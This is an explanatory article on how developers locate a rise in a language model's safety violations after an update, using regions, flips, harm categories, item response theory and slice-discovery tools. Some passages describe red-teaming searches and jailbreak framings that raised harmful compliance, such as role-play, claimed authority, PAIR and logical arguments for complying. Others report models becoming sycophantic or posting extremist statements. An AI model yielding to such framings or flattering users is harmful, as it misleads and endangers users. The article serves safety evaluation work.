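# Locating a Rise in a Model's Safety Failures: Regions of the Input Space and Minimal Explaining Sets

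## What it means to locate a rise in safety failures

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text in response to a prompt. Their developers write policies on what that text may contain. A policy might forbid instructions for making a nerve agent or encouragement of self-harm. No model follows its policy every time, so developers test each version on large collections of prompts and count the violations, which are responses that break the policy. The violation rate is the fraction of responses that are violations.

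Developers often change a model by retraining it, compressing it to run on cheaper hardware, or rewriting its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. Any such change is an update, and a worsening after an update is a regression. An engineer who learns that the violation rate rose from 1.7% to 2.8% knows that the model got worse, but not on which prompts. The extra violations may be spread across every kind of prompt, or nearly all of them may come from one kind, such as requests framed as fiction. Locating the rise means sorting the prompts into groups that a person can describe, comparing each group before and after the update, and picking out the few groups that account for most of the increase. Developers can then focus their repairs on those groups.

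### Measuring a violation rate

Measuring safety failures requires a set of prompts, the model's responses to them, and a judge, which is a person or model that labels each response as a violation or not. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a full-scale version, a benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons. Its prompts cover 12 categories of hazard, from violent crime to specialised financial or medical advice. Software sends each prompt to the system under test and records the response. Several language models then jointly label the response, and people check a small percentage of the labels. The score is the percentage of responses labelled as violations.

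Ghosh and colleagues give three main reasons why such a score is uncertain. The prompts are a sample from infinitely many possible prompts, the judge makes mistakes, and the model may answer the same prompt differently if asked again. They thought the judge's mistakes were the largest source of error in their own case. They had designed their judging panel of models to miss few violations, so it raised many false alarms.

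The same version of the same judge has to label the responses from both versions of the model. A biased judge can still give a valid comparison if its bias is the same for both, but changing the judge can change the bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared successive versions of language models that mark essays and found that all five version changes shifted the severity of the marks by more than chance would explain. The change from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 moved the marks by about two-thirds of a rubric step on each of five competencies. Marking essays differs from judging safety, but a similar shift between two safety runs would make failures appear to rise or fall even if the model's behavior had not changed.

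Even fixed judges can disagree with each other. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) used two models to label the same 11,470 responses from safety tests, and they agreed on 89.9%. Swapping the judge overturned none of the paper's main findings, but those concerned drops of 11 percentage points or more. Disagreement between judges could much more easily overturn a finding of a one-point rise.

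A model's responses to the same prompt also vary at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimated that a test with one response per prompt misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and recommended at least three responses. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) ran the same benchmark five times on the same model and found enough variation to change how a researcher would interpret the result. Some violations are so rare that a handful of responses will almost never catch them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) drew 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests, and the number of requests with at least one harmful response grew by a factor of 6 to 60. It is therefore better to treat each prompt as having some probability of producing a violation, which a run with one response per prompt samples only once.

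### Why an update can raise the rate

The most studied cause is fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller, specialised set of examples. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reviews earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training, by an amount that depended on which examples the researchers chose. In its own experiments, the researchers train a model to answer harmless prompts that it at first refuses, then look for the conditions under which it also starts to answer harmful requests. *DataShield* (2026) examined the internal activity of models before and after harmless fine-tuning. The models still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, but had become more likely to comply. This is evidence about the mechanism, but it doesn't show whether the new violations fall on a few topics or on many.

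Compression can do similar damage. Quantization, the usual method, stores a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) at lower precision. *Q-resafe* (2025) assessed the mainstream techniques and found that all of them lowered safety. Kadadekar tested 51 combinations of model and compression level. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. In the worst case, a small Llama model, the quality score rose by more than 8 points while refusals fell by 68. An ordinary quality check can therefore miss a large drop in safety. Kadadekar is an independent researcher who tested single English prompts on models of at most about 7 billion parameters, so the figures can't be assumed to hold for large commercial systems.

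Sometimes a model's instructions cause the rise in failures. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began posting extremist statements on the social network X. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company blamed a code change that restored deprecated instructions and stayed live for 16 hours. The Decoder reported that those instructions told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect statements. Agents that write their own memories and tools can also change without anyone releasing a new version. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that experience gathered on harmless tasks can make such agents less safe.

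A new generation of a model is not necessarily safer than the last, either. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The measured failure rate fell in five families and rose in four. Only two of the nine changes could be distinguished from sampling noise, and both were increases. Grok's rate rose from 40.0% to 62.8%, and GPT's rose by 14.9 percentage points.

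A rise in failures can be located only if the test prompts include some on which the failure can appear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI believes that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, helped to weaken the signal that had kept flattery in check. The company's offline evaluations "generally looked good", and none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. No way of dividing the test prompts would have located the problem, because the prompts did not bring it out.

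### Why the overall figure does not say where

A violation rate is an average, and the rates for different kinds of prompts can vary widely. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), the reference model gave unsafe responses to 1.2% of prompts overall, but to 0.3% of those on indiscriminate weapons and 3.0% of those on sex-related crimes. Many of the tested systems also behaved quite differently depending on whether the prompt came from a typical, malicious or vulnerable user.

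Changes in an average are even harder to interpret, because improvements cancel regressions. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 benchmark questions to three successive GPT models, 50 times each. They compared three upgrades on three benchmarks, and in all nine comparisons some questions had become reliably easier for the newer model and others reliably harder. On olympiad mathematics, accuracy rose by 7.3 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, yet GPT-5.5 did reliably worse on 6% of the questions. These percentages don't measure how much safety behaviour changes, since Xu and Wu tested only accuracy, but improvements and regressions cancel in any average.

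An overall rate can also change because of a mix shift, where the share of prompts from each region changes but no region's rate does. For example, if a developer measures violations in live traffic and users start sending more of the prompts that were always risky, the overall rate goes up. Running the same set of prompts on both versions of the model rules this out.

### Regions, flips and contributions

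A region is a set of prompts or conversations that fit a stated description, such as "requests about self-harm framed as role-play". Much of the literature uses the term "slice" instead.

A flip is a prompt whose verdict differs between the two versions. It is a new violation if only the new version's response is unacceptable, and a fixed violation if only the old version's was. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, includes a similar statistic: the probability that a random request receives a different type of outcome, such as an answer or a refusal, from version t+1 than from version t. A high value isn't necessarily a failure, since the changes may be improvements, but the requests whose outcomes changed are the ones to inspect. The statistic misses changes within one type of outcome. Counting flips likewise misses changes within one verdict, such as a violation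 that becomes more dangerous.

A region's contribution is its new violations minus its fixed ones. For a region R with N(R) new and F(R) fixed violations,

c(R) = N(R) − F(R).

When both versions answer the same prompts once each, c(R) is also the number of violations in R after the update minus the number before. Dividing c(R) by the increase over all prompts gives the region's share of the increase. A region that improved has a negative share. The shares add up to 100% if the regions cover every prompt without overlapping. If regions overlap, the sum counts some flips twice.

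An explaining set is a set of regions that together account for at least a stated share of the increase, such as 80% or 90%, with every flip counted once. The set of all regions meets this definition because it explains the whole increase, but it doesn't narrow down where the increase happened. An engineer therefore wants a set that explains a large share of the increase with few regions and low coverage, which is the fraction of all prompts that fall inside the selected regions.

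### A worked example

The figures below are invented. A developer runs 10,000 prompts on the old and new versions of a model and collects one response per prompt from each. Each prompt concerns self-harm, dangerous chemistry or harassment, and is either direct or role-play. In a direct prompt, the user asks outright. In a role-play prompt, the user asks the model to answer as a character in a story.

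| Invented example | Prompts | Violations before | Violations after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-harm, direct | 2,000 | 20 | 22 |
| Self-harm, role-play | 1,000 | 20 | 60 |
| Chemistry, direct | 2,500 | 25 | 24 |
| Chemistry, role-play | 500 | 15 | 20 |
| Harassment, direct | 3,000 | 60 | 63 |
| Harassment, role-play | 1,000 | 30 | 91 |
| All prompts | 10,000 | 170 (1.70%) | 280 (2.80%) |

The total rises by 110 violations. Direct requests about self-harm make up 20% of the prompts and account for 2 of the added violations, or 1.8%. Because 2 is a net figure, it could come from two new violations and none fixed, or from twelve new and ten fixed, and the table does not show which.

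The six rows are only one set of regions that could explain the 110. "All self-harm prompts" and "all role-play prompts" are also regions, and they share a thousand prompts. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### From regions to repair

Answering the question, and acting on the answer, takes a chain of steps.

1. Propose regions. A safety policy supplies some ready-made, and algorithms can find others in the data.
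2. Compare each region's violation rate before and after the update, and decide which differences are larger than chance would produce. Anyone who tests hundreds of regions will see a few worsen by luck. The false discovery rate is the expected fraction of reported regions that did not in fact change.
3. Divide the increase among the regions, keeping changes in their rates apart from any mix shift.
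4. Select a small explaining set.
5. Repair the model on the selected regions, for instance with new training examples, while limiting the share of other prompts that get worse.
6. Test again on held-out prompts, which the developer kept out of the search for regions.

No published method appears to carry out this whole sequence of steps for safety violations in language models. Researchers developed methods for the individual steps with other purposes in mind. Slice discovery methods search for groups of inputs on which a model makes unusually many errors. Statisticians have tools for comparing rates and decomposing the differences between them, and engineers who run large online services have methods for tracing a jump in errors to particular parts of the system. A technique that works on accuracy or server data may well work on safety violations, but it needs to be tested there because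 violations are rare and their labels are noisy.

### Inputs and weights

The chain locates failures among the inputs. Other research looks inside the model for the weights that make it refuse harmful requests, so that developers can freeze or restore them. Confusingly, these sets of weights are also called "safety regions". Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested four such methods and found that the regions identified from ten different datasets overlapped poorly. The common part was mostly between 28% and 72% of the combined set, and in one case only 1%. The researchers present this as a finding about the consistency of current methods, and do not deny that the methods can be effective in particular settings.

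A search among inputs needs only prompts, responses and labels, so a customer without access to the weights can run one. The search cannot reveal what changed inside the model.

### What a good region needs

A region's description must let a person or a classifier decide whether a new prompt belongs to the region, as "role-play requests about harassment" does. "Prompts on which the new version fails" doesn't qualify, because applying it requires first running the model and because it would explain any increase. A numbered cluster from an algorithm doesn't qualify either until someone has described what its prompts have in common and checked that the description picks out the same prompts.

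A region also needs enough prompts to measure its violation rate. Narrower regions locate the problem more precisely but contain fewer prompts. In the invented example, chemistry role-play has 500 prompts, so a single violation changes its rate by 0.2 percentage points. A region of 50 prompts with a true rate of 1% would contain half a violation on average, and a doubling of that rate would be almost impossible to detect.

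Lastly, the description should be specific enough for an engineer repairing the model to collect or write more prompts of the same kind. Hazard categories are not always specific enough for this. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that later versions of their benchmark could also group results by the type of user and by the technique used to get round a model's safeguards, or by several characteristics at once. They also note that a prompt in the defamation category may draw a response that contains no defamation but helps with some other crime. Because a region defined on prompts describes only what users asked for, the engineer still has to read the responses to learn what went wrong.

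## Regions fixed in advance: policy categories, attributes and grids

The simplest regions are the harm categories that a policy or benchmark already names, such as fraud or self-harm. Developers often break down results by these categories in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Because the categories are fixed before the test, developers can compare two versions of a model just by counting each version's violations in each category.

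### Harm categories

Benchmarks differ in how finely they divide harm. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) takes its categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies and arranges them in a tree, with 4 broad headings at the top, then 16, then 45, and 314 narrow categories at the bottom. Language models drafted prompts for each narrow category and people revised them. The finished set has 5,694 prompts, about 18 per narrow category.

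Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) instead built the categories in *SORRY-Bench* from those of ten earlier datasets, merging them and splitting up vague ones such as "illegal activities". GPT-4 then sorted the old prompts into the new categories. Four of the researchers read the prompts that didn't fit, and added or divided categories until they agreed that no more changes were needed. This produced 44 categories, and they wrote or collected ten prompts for each. The earlier datasets had over three times as many prompts about fraud as about self-harm, so their overall failure rates mostly reflected the topics with the most prompts. Using the same number of prompts for each category fixes that, but doesn't match how often users send each kind of request.

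Narrow categories can reveal differences that broad ones hide. Of AIR-Bench's 45 mid-level categories, models refused hate speech most consistently. Yet many models that refused to write hate speech about people's age often agreed when the target was occupation or genetic information. But with only 18 prompts in a subcategory, a single violation changes the violation rate by more than 5 percentage points.

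Answering a prompt in a policy category also doesn't necessarily break the policy. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, checked ten prompts from another benchmark's political activities category. Under OpenAI's policy, answering was clearly a violation for one prompt, borderline for seven, and clearly allowed for two. If an update makes a model more willing to answer harmless questions, a category like this will show a rise in "violations" even though nothing has gone wrong.

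Developers' policies also change. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4o mostly answers requests for advice on adult content, which most earlier versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had refused. OpenAI's published rules of May 2024 allow such answers. SORRY-Bench therefore measures how often a model fulfils requests and lets developers disregard categories they consider acceptable. Anyone using it to locate a regression has to decide which categories to disregard before comparing versions.

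### Crossing attributes

Topic is only one attribute of a prompt. Others include its framing, language and length, the number of turns in the conversation, and the tools the model can use. Picking one value for each attribute defines a cell, such as "harassment, in Thai, as role-play".

Some attributes affect a model's behaviour on many topics at once. Xie and colleagues rewrote their 440 prompts in 20 ways, including slang, technical language, appeals to authority and translations, and tested eight models on them. Technical language raised every model's fulfilment rate by 8 to 19 percentage points. Role-play lowered the rate by 4 points in one Llama model and raised it by 30 in a Mistral model. These are averages over all 44 topics, so breaking the results down by topic alone could not have identified the cause of these changes.

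The invented example from the first section shows the same problem. When we group the prompts by topic, self-harm gained 42 violations and harassment gained 64. These two topics account for 106 of the 110 added violations, but they contain 70% of the prompts. When we group the prompts by framing, role-play also accounts for 106 of the 110, but it contains only 25% of the prompts.

The number of cells grows very quickly when every attribute is crossed with every other. Crossing 45 topics, 10 languages and 6 framings makes 2,700 cells, so 10,000 prompts leave an average of 3.7 per cell. Adding three ranges of length, single or multiple turns, and the presence or absence of tools would make 32,400 cells, of which at least 22,400 would be empty.

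Violations are even scarcer. The invented example has 170 violations before the update and 280 after, so at least 2,530 of the 2,700 cells would contain none before and at least 2,420 would contain none after. Most cells would show a rate of 0% both times. In a cell with four prompts, one new violation would raise the rate from 0% to 25%, whether it came from the update or from chance.

Developers can write prompts for every cell instead of relying on what users send, as SORRY-Bench does. Its 21 styles (the original wording and 20 rewrites), crossed with 44 topics, make 924 cells of ten prompts each. With so few prompts, one violation changes a cell's rate by 10 percentage points. Comparing all 440 prompts in one style, or all 210 on one topic, is more reliable, but a failure that occurs only when a particular style and topic are combined may not show up in those totals.

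### Language as an attribute

A statistical model fitted to the whole grid can produce estimates for cells with little data. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) does this with item response theory, a method from exam analysis. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, based on which students answered which questions correctly. Here the students are language models, the questions are harmful prompts, and a correct answer is a safe response.

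The researchers tested 16 models under up to four sampling settings each, for a total of 61 configurations. They used 315 prompts, each in ten languages, and collected ten responses to each version from every configuration. They then used GPT-5.2 to judge the roughly 1.9 million responses.

The simplest version of the theory subtracts the prompt's difficulty from the model's robustness and converts the result into a probability. Zhang and colleagues added terms for language. For model j, prompt i and language L,

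P(safe) = σ( α(i) × [θ(j) + δ(j,L) − β(i) − γ(L) − τ(i,L)] ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The other terms are:

- θ(j), the model's general robustness, and β(i), the prompt's difficulty in English;
- α(i), how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones;
- γ(L), the difficulty that the language adds to every prompt for every model;
- δ(j,L), how much this model's robustness in the language differs from its robustness in English;
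- τ(i,L), the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language that the other terms leave unexplained.

The last three are zero for English, the reference language. In an invented example, a model has robustness 2, a prompt has difficulty 0.5, α is 1 and δ is 0. The probability of a safe response in English is then σ(1.5), or 82%. In a language that adds 0.3 to every prompt's difficulty, the probability falls to 77%. If that language adds a further 2 to the difficulty of this particular prompt, it falls to 31%.

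The data alone cannot separate γ from τ, because adding 1 to γ(L) and subtracting 1 from every τ(i,L) leaves all the predictions unchanged. The researchers therefore chose 40 anchor prompts whose difficulty seemed to vary least between languages, and held τ close to zero for those. For the other prompts, they assumed that most values of τ are small unless the data indicate otherwise. The choice of anchors is imperfect. In a simulation where half of the prompts had a language gap, with gaps resembling those in the real data, 27% of the chosen anchors had one.

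The results are evidence against treating "languages with little training data" as a weak region for every model. In 22 of the 61 configurations, the failure rate was highest in English. Across the Grok configurations, the rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Removing the responses that showed incomprehension changed the rates by less than a percentage point, so failure to understand the prompts did not explain the difference.

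Even a cell defined by language and topic may be too coarse. In a linear regression, language and harm category explained only 8.2% of the variation in τ. That figure excludes the general effects of language, which γ and δ had already absorbed. The remaining gaps are mostly specific to individual prompts, and some come from errors in the dataset. One prompt about hot-wiring a car produced seven of the 15 largest gaps, and its Bengali translation asked how to warm up a car.

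Zhang and colleagues compared different models rather than versions of one model before and after an update. Their equation could be applied to the old and new versions as if they were two models, and a fall in δ(j,L) would then suggest that the new version was less robust in language L. But the equation has no term for a topic on which only the new version became worse, because θ(j) is a single robustness figure for all topics and the prompt terms are the same for every model. They justify the single figure by showing that models that refuse one kind of harm generally refuse the others, but an update could still weaken one model on one topic.

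### Grids filled by search

Search offers another way to deal with empty cells. MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune (2015) described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, looks for the best solution in every cell of a grid. One of their examples is finding the fastest robot for each combination of height and weight. It works as follows:

1. The user chooses a score to maximise and a few features to vary, and divides the range of each feature into steps. The steps form the grid.
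2. The program generates some random solutions, measures their features and scores, and keeps the highest-scoring one in each cell.
3. It picks an occupied cell at random, makes an altered copy of the solution there, and measures the copy.
4. The copy goes into the cell that matches its own features, provided that the cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring solution.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the budget runs out.

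To map safety failures, researchers use prompts instead of robots and measure harm instead of speed, so each cell keeps the worst case found. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) used a 25-by-25 grid whose axes were how indirectly a prompt makes its request and how much authority the user claims. A language model placed each prompt on both axes. Two other models judged the responses in ten harm categories, and the highest category score, between 0 and 1, became the prompt's score. Each search began with 100 prompts and ran for 15,000 steps.

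| Results from Munshi and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of the 625 cells filled | 63% | 36% | 72% |
| Cells with a score above 0.5 | 370 | 146 | 0 |
| Highest score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Mean score of filled cells | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.47 |

Nearly every filled cell in Llama-3-8B's map exceeded the harm threshold of 0.5, while GPT-OSS-20B's harmful cells were concentrated in certain parts of the grid. GPT-5-Mini had no harmful cells, but that result depends on the threshold the researchers chose. Its scores averaged 0.47 and never exceeded 0.50, so a threshold of 0.45 would have classed at least a third of its filled cells as harmful.

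Munshi and colleagues recommend such maps for regression testing between versions, but the score in a cell records the worst response found after many attempts, not the violation rate. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a prompt with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. A cell where violations are rare can therefore have the same score as one where they are common.

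One measure can also change without the other. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts from two Llama 2 models, varying the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. The success rate for single responses stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. An update could likewise darken a worst-case map without changing the violation rate. Conversely, a large increase in Llama-3-8B's violation rate might barely change its map, which is already close to the maximum.

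An empty cell is not necessarily safe. According to Mouret and Clune, a cell may stay empty because no solution with those features exists or because the search failed to find one. On GPT-OSS-20B, Munshi and colleagues also tried PAIR, a method in which one language model repeatedly revises prompts to get past another's safeguards. With the same budget, PAIR filled 395 cells and MAP-Elites filled 227, so at least 168 of the cells that MAP-Elites left empty were reachable. Although PAIR filled more cells, it found fewer harmful ones, 73 compared with 146 for MAP-Elites.

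Subtracting an old version's map from a new version's would not locate a regression, because each search adapts to its own target's responses. The same cell will usually hold different prompts on the two maps, or a prompt on only one. Repeated searches of an unchanged model can also disagree. In three shorter runs on Mistral Large 3, the number of harmful cells averaged 146 with a standard deviation of 77. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the average was 95 and the standard deviation 1.7, so the noise has to be measured for each model.

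A sounder comparison would pool the prompts from both searches, send each one several times to both versions, and have the same judge label all the responses. Fresh responses are necessary because the search kept prompts for their high scores, some of which were due to chance or judge errors. This would give each version a violation rate in each cell on the same prompts, although those prompts would still be selected by a search rather than sampled from what users send.

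### The case for and against fixed regions

Fixed regions let evaluators track the same quantity over many updates. If the fraud category keeps its definition and prompts, its failure rate in one version can be compared with its rate in the next. Naming the regions before seeing the results also prevents anyone from drawing a boundary around whichever failures happened to occur, but testing many regions at once can still produce false alarms.

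The main weakness of a fixed list is that it contains only what its compilers thought of. Zeng and colleagues compared three earlier benchmarks with their own 45 categories, and the most comprehensive covered 32 of them. None of the three covered automated decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, so all three would have missed a regression there. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) criticises Zeng and colleagues' own benchmark, AIR-Bench, for testing only single-turn exchanges and for not specifying which risks might arise outside the institutional frameworks it draws on.

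Adding attributes helps only if someone has thought of the right one. SORRY-Bench's original 440 prompts are all plain instructions, and GPT-4o fulfilled 30% of them. When Xie and colleagues added a logical argument for complying, the figure rose to 90%. If an update made a model more susceptible to such arguments, the plain prompts might show no change in any of the benchmark's 44 categories.

The sensible approach that takes the least work is to start with broad policy categories and a few attributes known to matter, with enough prompts in each to measure a violation rate. If most of the increase falls in one or two of these regions, the engineer can start investigating there. If it is spread across all of them, either the update weakened the model in general or the new violations share a feature that the grid leaves out. Finding such a feature requires reading the failures or using an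 algorithm that learns regions from the data.

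## Regions learned from data: clusters, trees and concept combinations

Slice discovery methods find groups of error-prone inputs without anyone having to list the groups beforehand. Most follow four steps:

1. Embed the prompts. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. Group the prompts, taking into account both what they mean and whether the model failed on them.
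3. Name each group. A language model usually reads a sample of its members and writes a description.
4. Test the name. A person or a classifier picks out new prompts that fit the description, and the developer measures the error rate on those.

The second step has to balance meaning against error. One simple way is to define the distance between prompts a and b as

d(a,b)² = ‖e(a) − e(b)‖² + λ × [v(a) − v(b)]²,

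where e is the embedding and v is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. If λ is zero, the groups are just topics, and violations may be spread evenly across them. If λ is very large, the algorithm separates the violations from everything else and produces one group of "prompts on which the model fails", which describes nothing.

Domino (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) was an influential early method. It required a slice of the data to have a high error rate and to be coherent, meaning that its members share a feature a person could recognise. Domino placed images and text in the same embedding space, so it could describe a cluster of images with nearby words. *Failure Atlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that clusters from such methods often lacked coherence because embeddings mix many features together. Later methods therefore tag each item with attributes first and group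 the items by tag. Both approaches find failures only on inputs already in the dataset.

### How EvalTree builds its tree

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, arrange a benchmark's questions in a tree. The top node contains every question, the nodes below it contain smaller and smaller groups, and each branch ends in a single question. The program builds the tree in four stages:

1. GPT-4o mini reads each question with a reference answer and writes a phrase describing the skill it requires.
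2. An embedding model converts the phrase into numbers. Two questions with different wording but the same required skill should end up close together.
3. K-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters, splits the questions. The program tries every number of clusters from 2 to 10 and keeps the division with the highest silhouette score, which measures how much closer items are to their own cluster than to the next nearest. It then splits each cluster in the same way, until no division scores above zero.
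4. Working from the bottom up, GPT-4o mini summarises the descriptions of each node's children into a description of the node.

The tree depends only on the questions and reference answers, so two versions of a model can share one tree.

The program then looks for weak nodes. Suppose that a node has n questions, of which the model answers k correctly, and that the user has chosen an accuracy threshold τ. A binomial test calculates the probability of k or fewer correct answers if the true accuracy were τ:

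P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(n,i) τ^i (1 − τ)^(n−i), summed over i from 0 to k.

If this probability is below 5%, the node counts as weak. A safety engineer could use the same test in the other direction, setting τ to a tolerable violation rate and looking for nodes significantly above it.

The program reports a node only if the node is weak and all of its children with at least 20 questions are weak too. Otherwise it examines the children. It ignores nodes with fewer than five questions. It does not search inside a node it has reported, so the reported regions never overlap.

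### Why the children must be weak too

The rule about children prevents a broad label from hiding a narrow weakness. In Zeng and colleagues' example, a model is weak at algebra overall, but it does well on the four basic operations and badly on abstract algebra.

The invented example from the first section shows the rule at work. Suppose that the tree divides the prompts by topic and then by framing, that it stops there, and that the developer tolerates a violation rate of 2%. After the update, the results are:

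| Node | Violations | Rate | Significantly above 2%? | Reported? |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| All prompts | 280 of 10,000 | 2.8% | Yes | No |
| Self-harm | 82 of 3,000 | 2.7% | Yes | No |
| Self-harm, direct | 22 of 2,000 | 1.1% | No | No |
| Self-harm, role-play | 60 of 1,000 | 6.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Chemistry | 44 of 3,000 | 1.5% | No | No |
| Chemistry, direct | 24 of 2,500 | 1.0% | No | No |
| Chemistry, role-play | 20 of 500 | 4.0% | Yes | Yes |
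| Harassment | 154 of 4,000 | 3.9% | Yes | No |
| Harassment, direct | 63 of 3,000 | 2.1% | No | No |
| Harassment, role-play | 91 of 1,000 | 9.1% | Yes | Yes |

The rule about child nodes makes the program report the three role-play nodes. Without it, the program would report "all prompts" and stop. If it started one level down, it would report "harassment", even though three-quarters of those prompts are direct requests, whose failure rate is barely above the tolerated one.

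The order in which the tree divides the prompts affects which regions the program reports. If the tree had divided them by framing first, the program would have reported a single region, "role-play", because that node and its three children are all weak. Both results contain the same 2,500 prompts, but the engineer can see that the topics share a cause only from the single region. The program chooses the divisions automatically, so the user can't be sure that the most useful attribute will come first.

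The default sizes also need to change for rare violations. Real trees keep dividing down to single prompts, so self-harm role-play would have many small children. At a tolerated rate of 2%, a child with 20 prompts needs three violations to count as weak. If its true rate is 6%, the chance of that is only about one in nine, so most children would not count as weak and the program would not report their parent. Setting the minimum child size to 300 largely solves this, because a child of that size needs 11 violations and would have 18 on average. It is also too easy for tiny nodes to count as weak, since two violations among five prompts are enough and a judge could easily report that many by mistake.

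Zeng and colleagues do not correct for testing many nodes at once. They suggest accounting for this when choosing τ, but the user then does not know the false discovery rate.

### How well EvalTree finds weaknesses

Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two other methods that use language models. In TextDiff, a model reads 50 failures and 50 successes and proposes 20 possible weaknesses. QualEval lists 20 capabilities and assigns each question to two of them. The comparison used the MATH set of mathematics problems and 10,000 requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. None of the tests measured safety violations.

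To test the names, the researchers found weaknesses on one part of each benchmark, then had GPT-4o mini pick out the questions in the other part that matched each name. On average, the models did worst on the questions that matched EvalTree's names. But some names matched questions that were only slightly harder than average. For example, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 46.5% of the questions matching a weakness in "numerical properties and representations", compared with 48.7% of all test questions.

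Another experiment used simulated results, so the researchers knew the true weaknesses. They wrote ten weaknesses, gave an imaginary model a 70% chance of answering an ordinary question correctly, and multiplied that chance by a factor d for each weakness the question involved. With d set to 0.2, a question involving one weakness had a 14% chance. They then used the F1 score to measure how well the questions matching the weaknesses each method named overlapped with those matching the true ones. F1 combines precision (the share of questions the method picked out that involved a true weakness) with recall (the share of questions involving a true weakness that the method picked out). When each method named ten weaknesses for the maths problems, EvalTree scored 0.75, TextDiff 0.64 and QualEval 0.52.

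These weaknesses were much larger than a typical safety regression. Even the mildest setting halved the model's accuracy, from 70% to 35%, whereas in the invented example the share of safe responses to self-harm role-play falls from 98% to 94%. The experiment is therefore evidence that EvalTree can find large gaps in ability, but not that it can find small changes in rare failures.

EvalTree was also cheaper. When finding 20 weaknesses on MATH, TextDiff's language-model use cost about 20 times as much as EvalTree's, and QualEval's cost about eight times as much.

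### Searching for new failures

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) generates new questions during its search to find weaknesses that the existing prompts miss, then clusters the failures. It starts from benchmark questions and uses two strategies. The first prompts a language model to write a question on a topic far from those already explored, to find new weak areas. The second makes small changes to an existing question to see whether a failure recurs.

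The program divides its budget using Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries many branches and returns more often to those that have paid off. When choosing among the questions derived from question u, it gives each question v the score

p(v) + β √(ln N(u) / N(v)).

Here p(v) is the share of new questions derived from v that the model got wrong, and N counts how often the program has used a question. The constant β sets how much the program favours questions it has rarely used. Suppose β is 1 and the program has used u 20 times. A question with six failures in ten uses scores 0.60 + 0.55 = 1.15, and one with a single failure in two uses scores 0.50 + 1.22 = 1.72. The program picks the second question, despite its lower failure rate, because it has used that question less often.

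After the search, GPT-5.2 describes what went wrong in each failed answer. The program embeds this description along with the question, because embedding the question alone would mostly group failures by topic. The HDBSCAN algorithm then finds dense groups and leaves out isolated failures as noise. To name a group, a language model reads a few failures from its centre and several from its edge. Each edge failure is paired with a similar question that the tested model answered correctly. The pairs show where the failures stop, which helps keep the name from being too broad. For a safety region, such a pair could be a role-play request that produced a violation and a similar one that the tested model refused.

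In all four models that the researchers compared this way, the method found more clusters, and smaller ones, than the benchmarks' own failures formed. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it found ten clusters instead of four. But 32% to 51% of the failures fitted no cluster in the five models for which Huang and colleagues report this figure. If the 280 violations in the invented example behaved similarly, 89 to 141 of them would fit no cluster. An engineer who wanted regions that explained 80% of the violations could not rely on the clusters alone, unless the clusters' names also fitted many of the leftover violations.

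All of these questions had a correct answer, which the program could check with web searches and Python code. Safety violations have no correct answer to check against, so a version adapted to find them would depend on a judge, and its search would also turn up cases where the judge was wrong. Huang and colleagues leave open-ended questions to future work.

### The shortest combination that triggers a failure

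Another approach builds regions from concepts, so every region has a readable description from the start. Chen and colleagues apply it to image generators, which make pictures from text. Their program, FailureAtlas, has a vocabulary of 758 entities, such as "dog", and 437 attributes, such as "jumping". It works in layers:

1. It tests every entity alone. The image generator makes 25 pictures for each prompt, and a second model, which can read images, checks whether they show what the prompt asked for.
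2. If fewer than 80% of the checks succeed, the program records a failure and tests no longer combinations built on that one.
3. It adds one attribute to each entity that succeeded, tests the new combinations, and then repeats the process with a second attribute.

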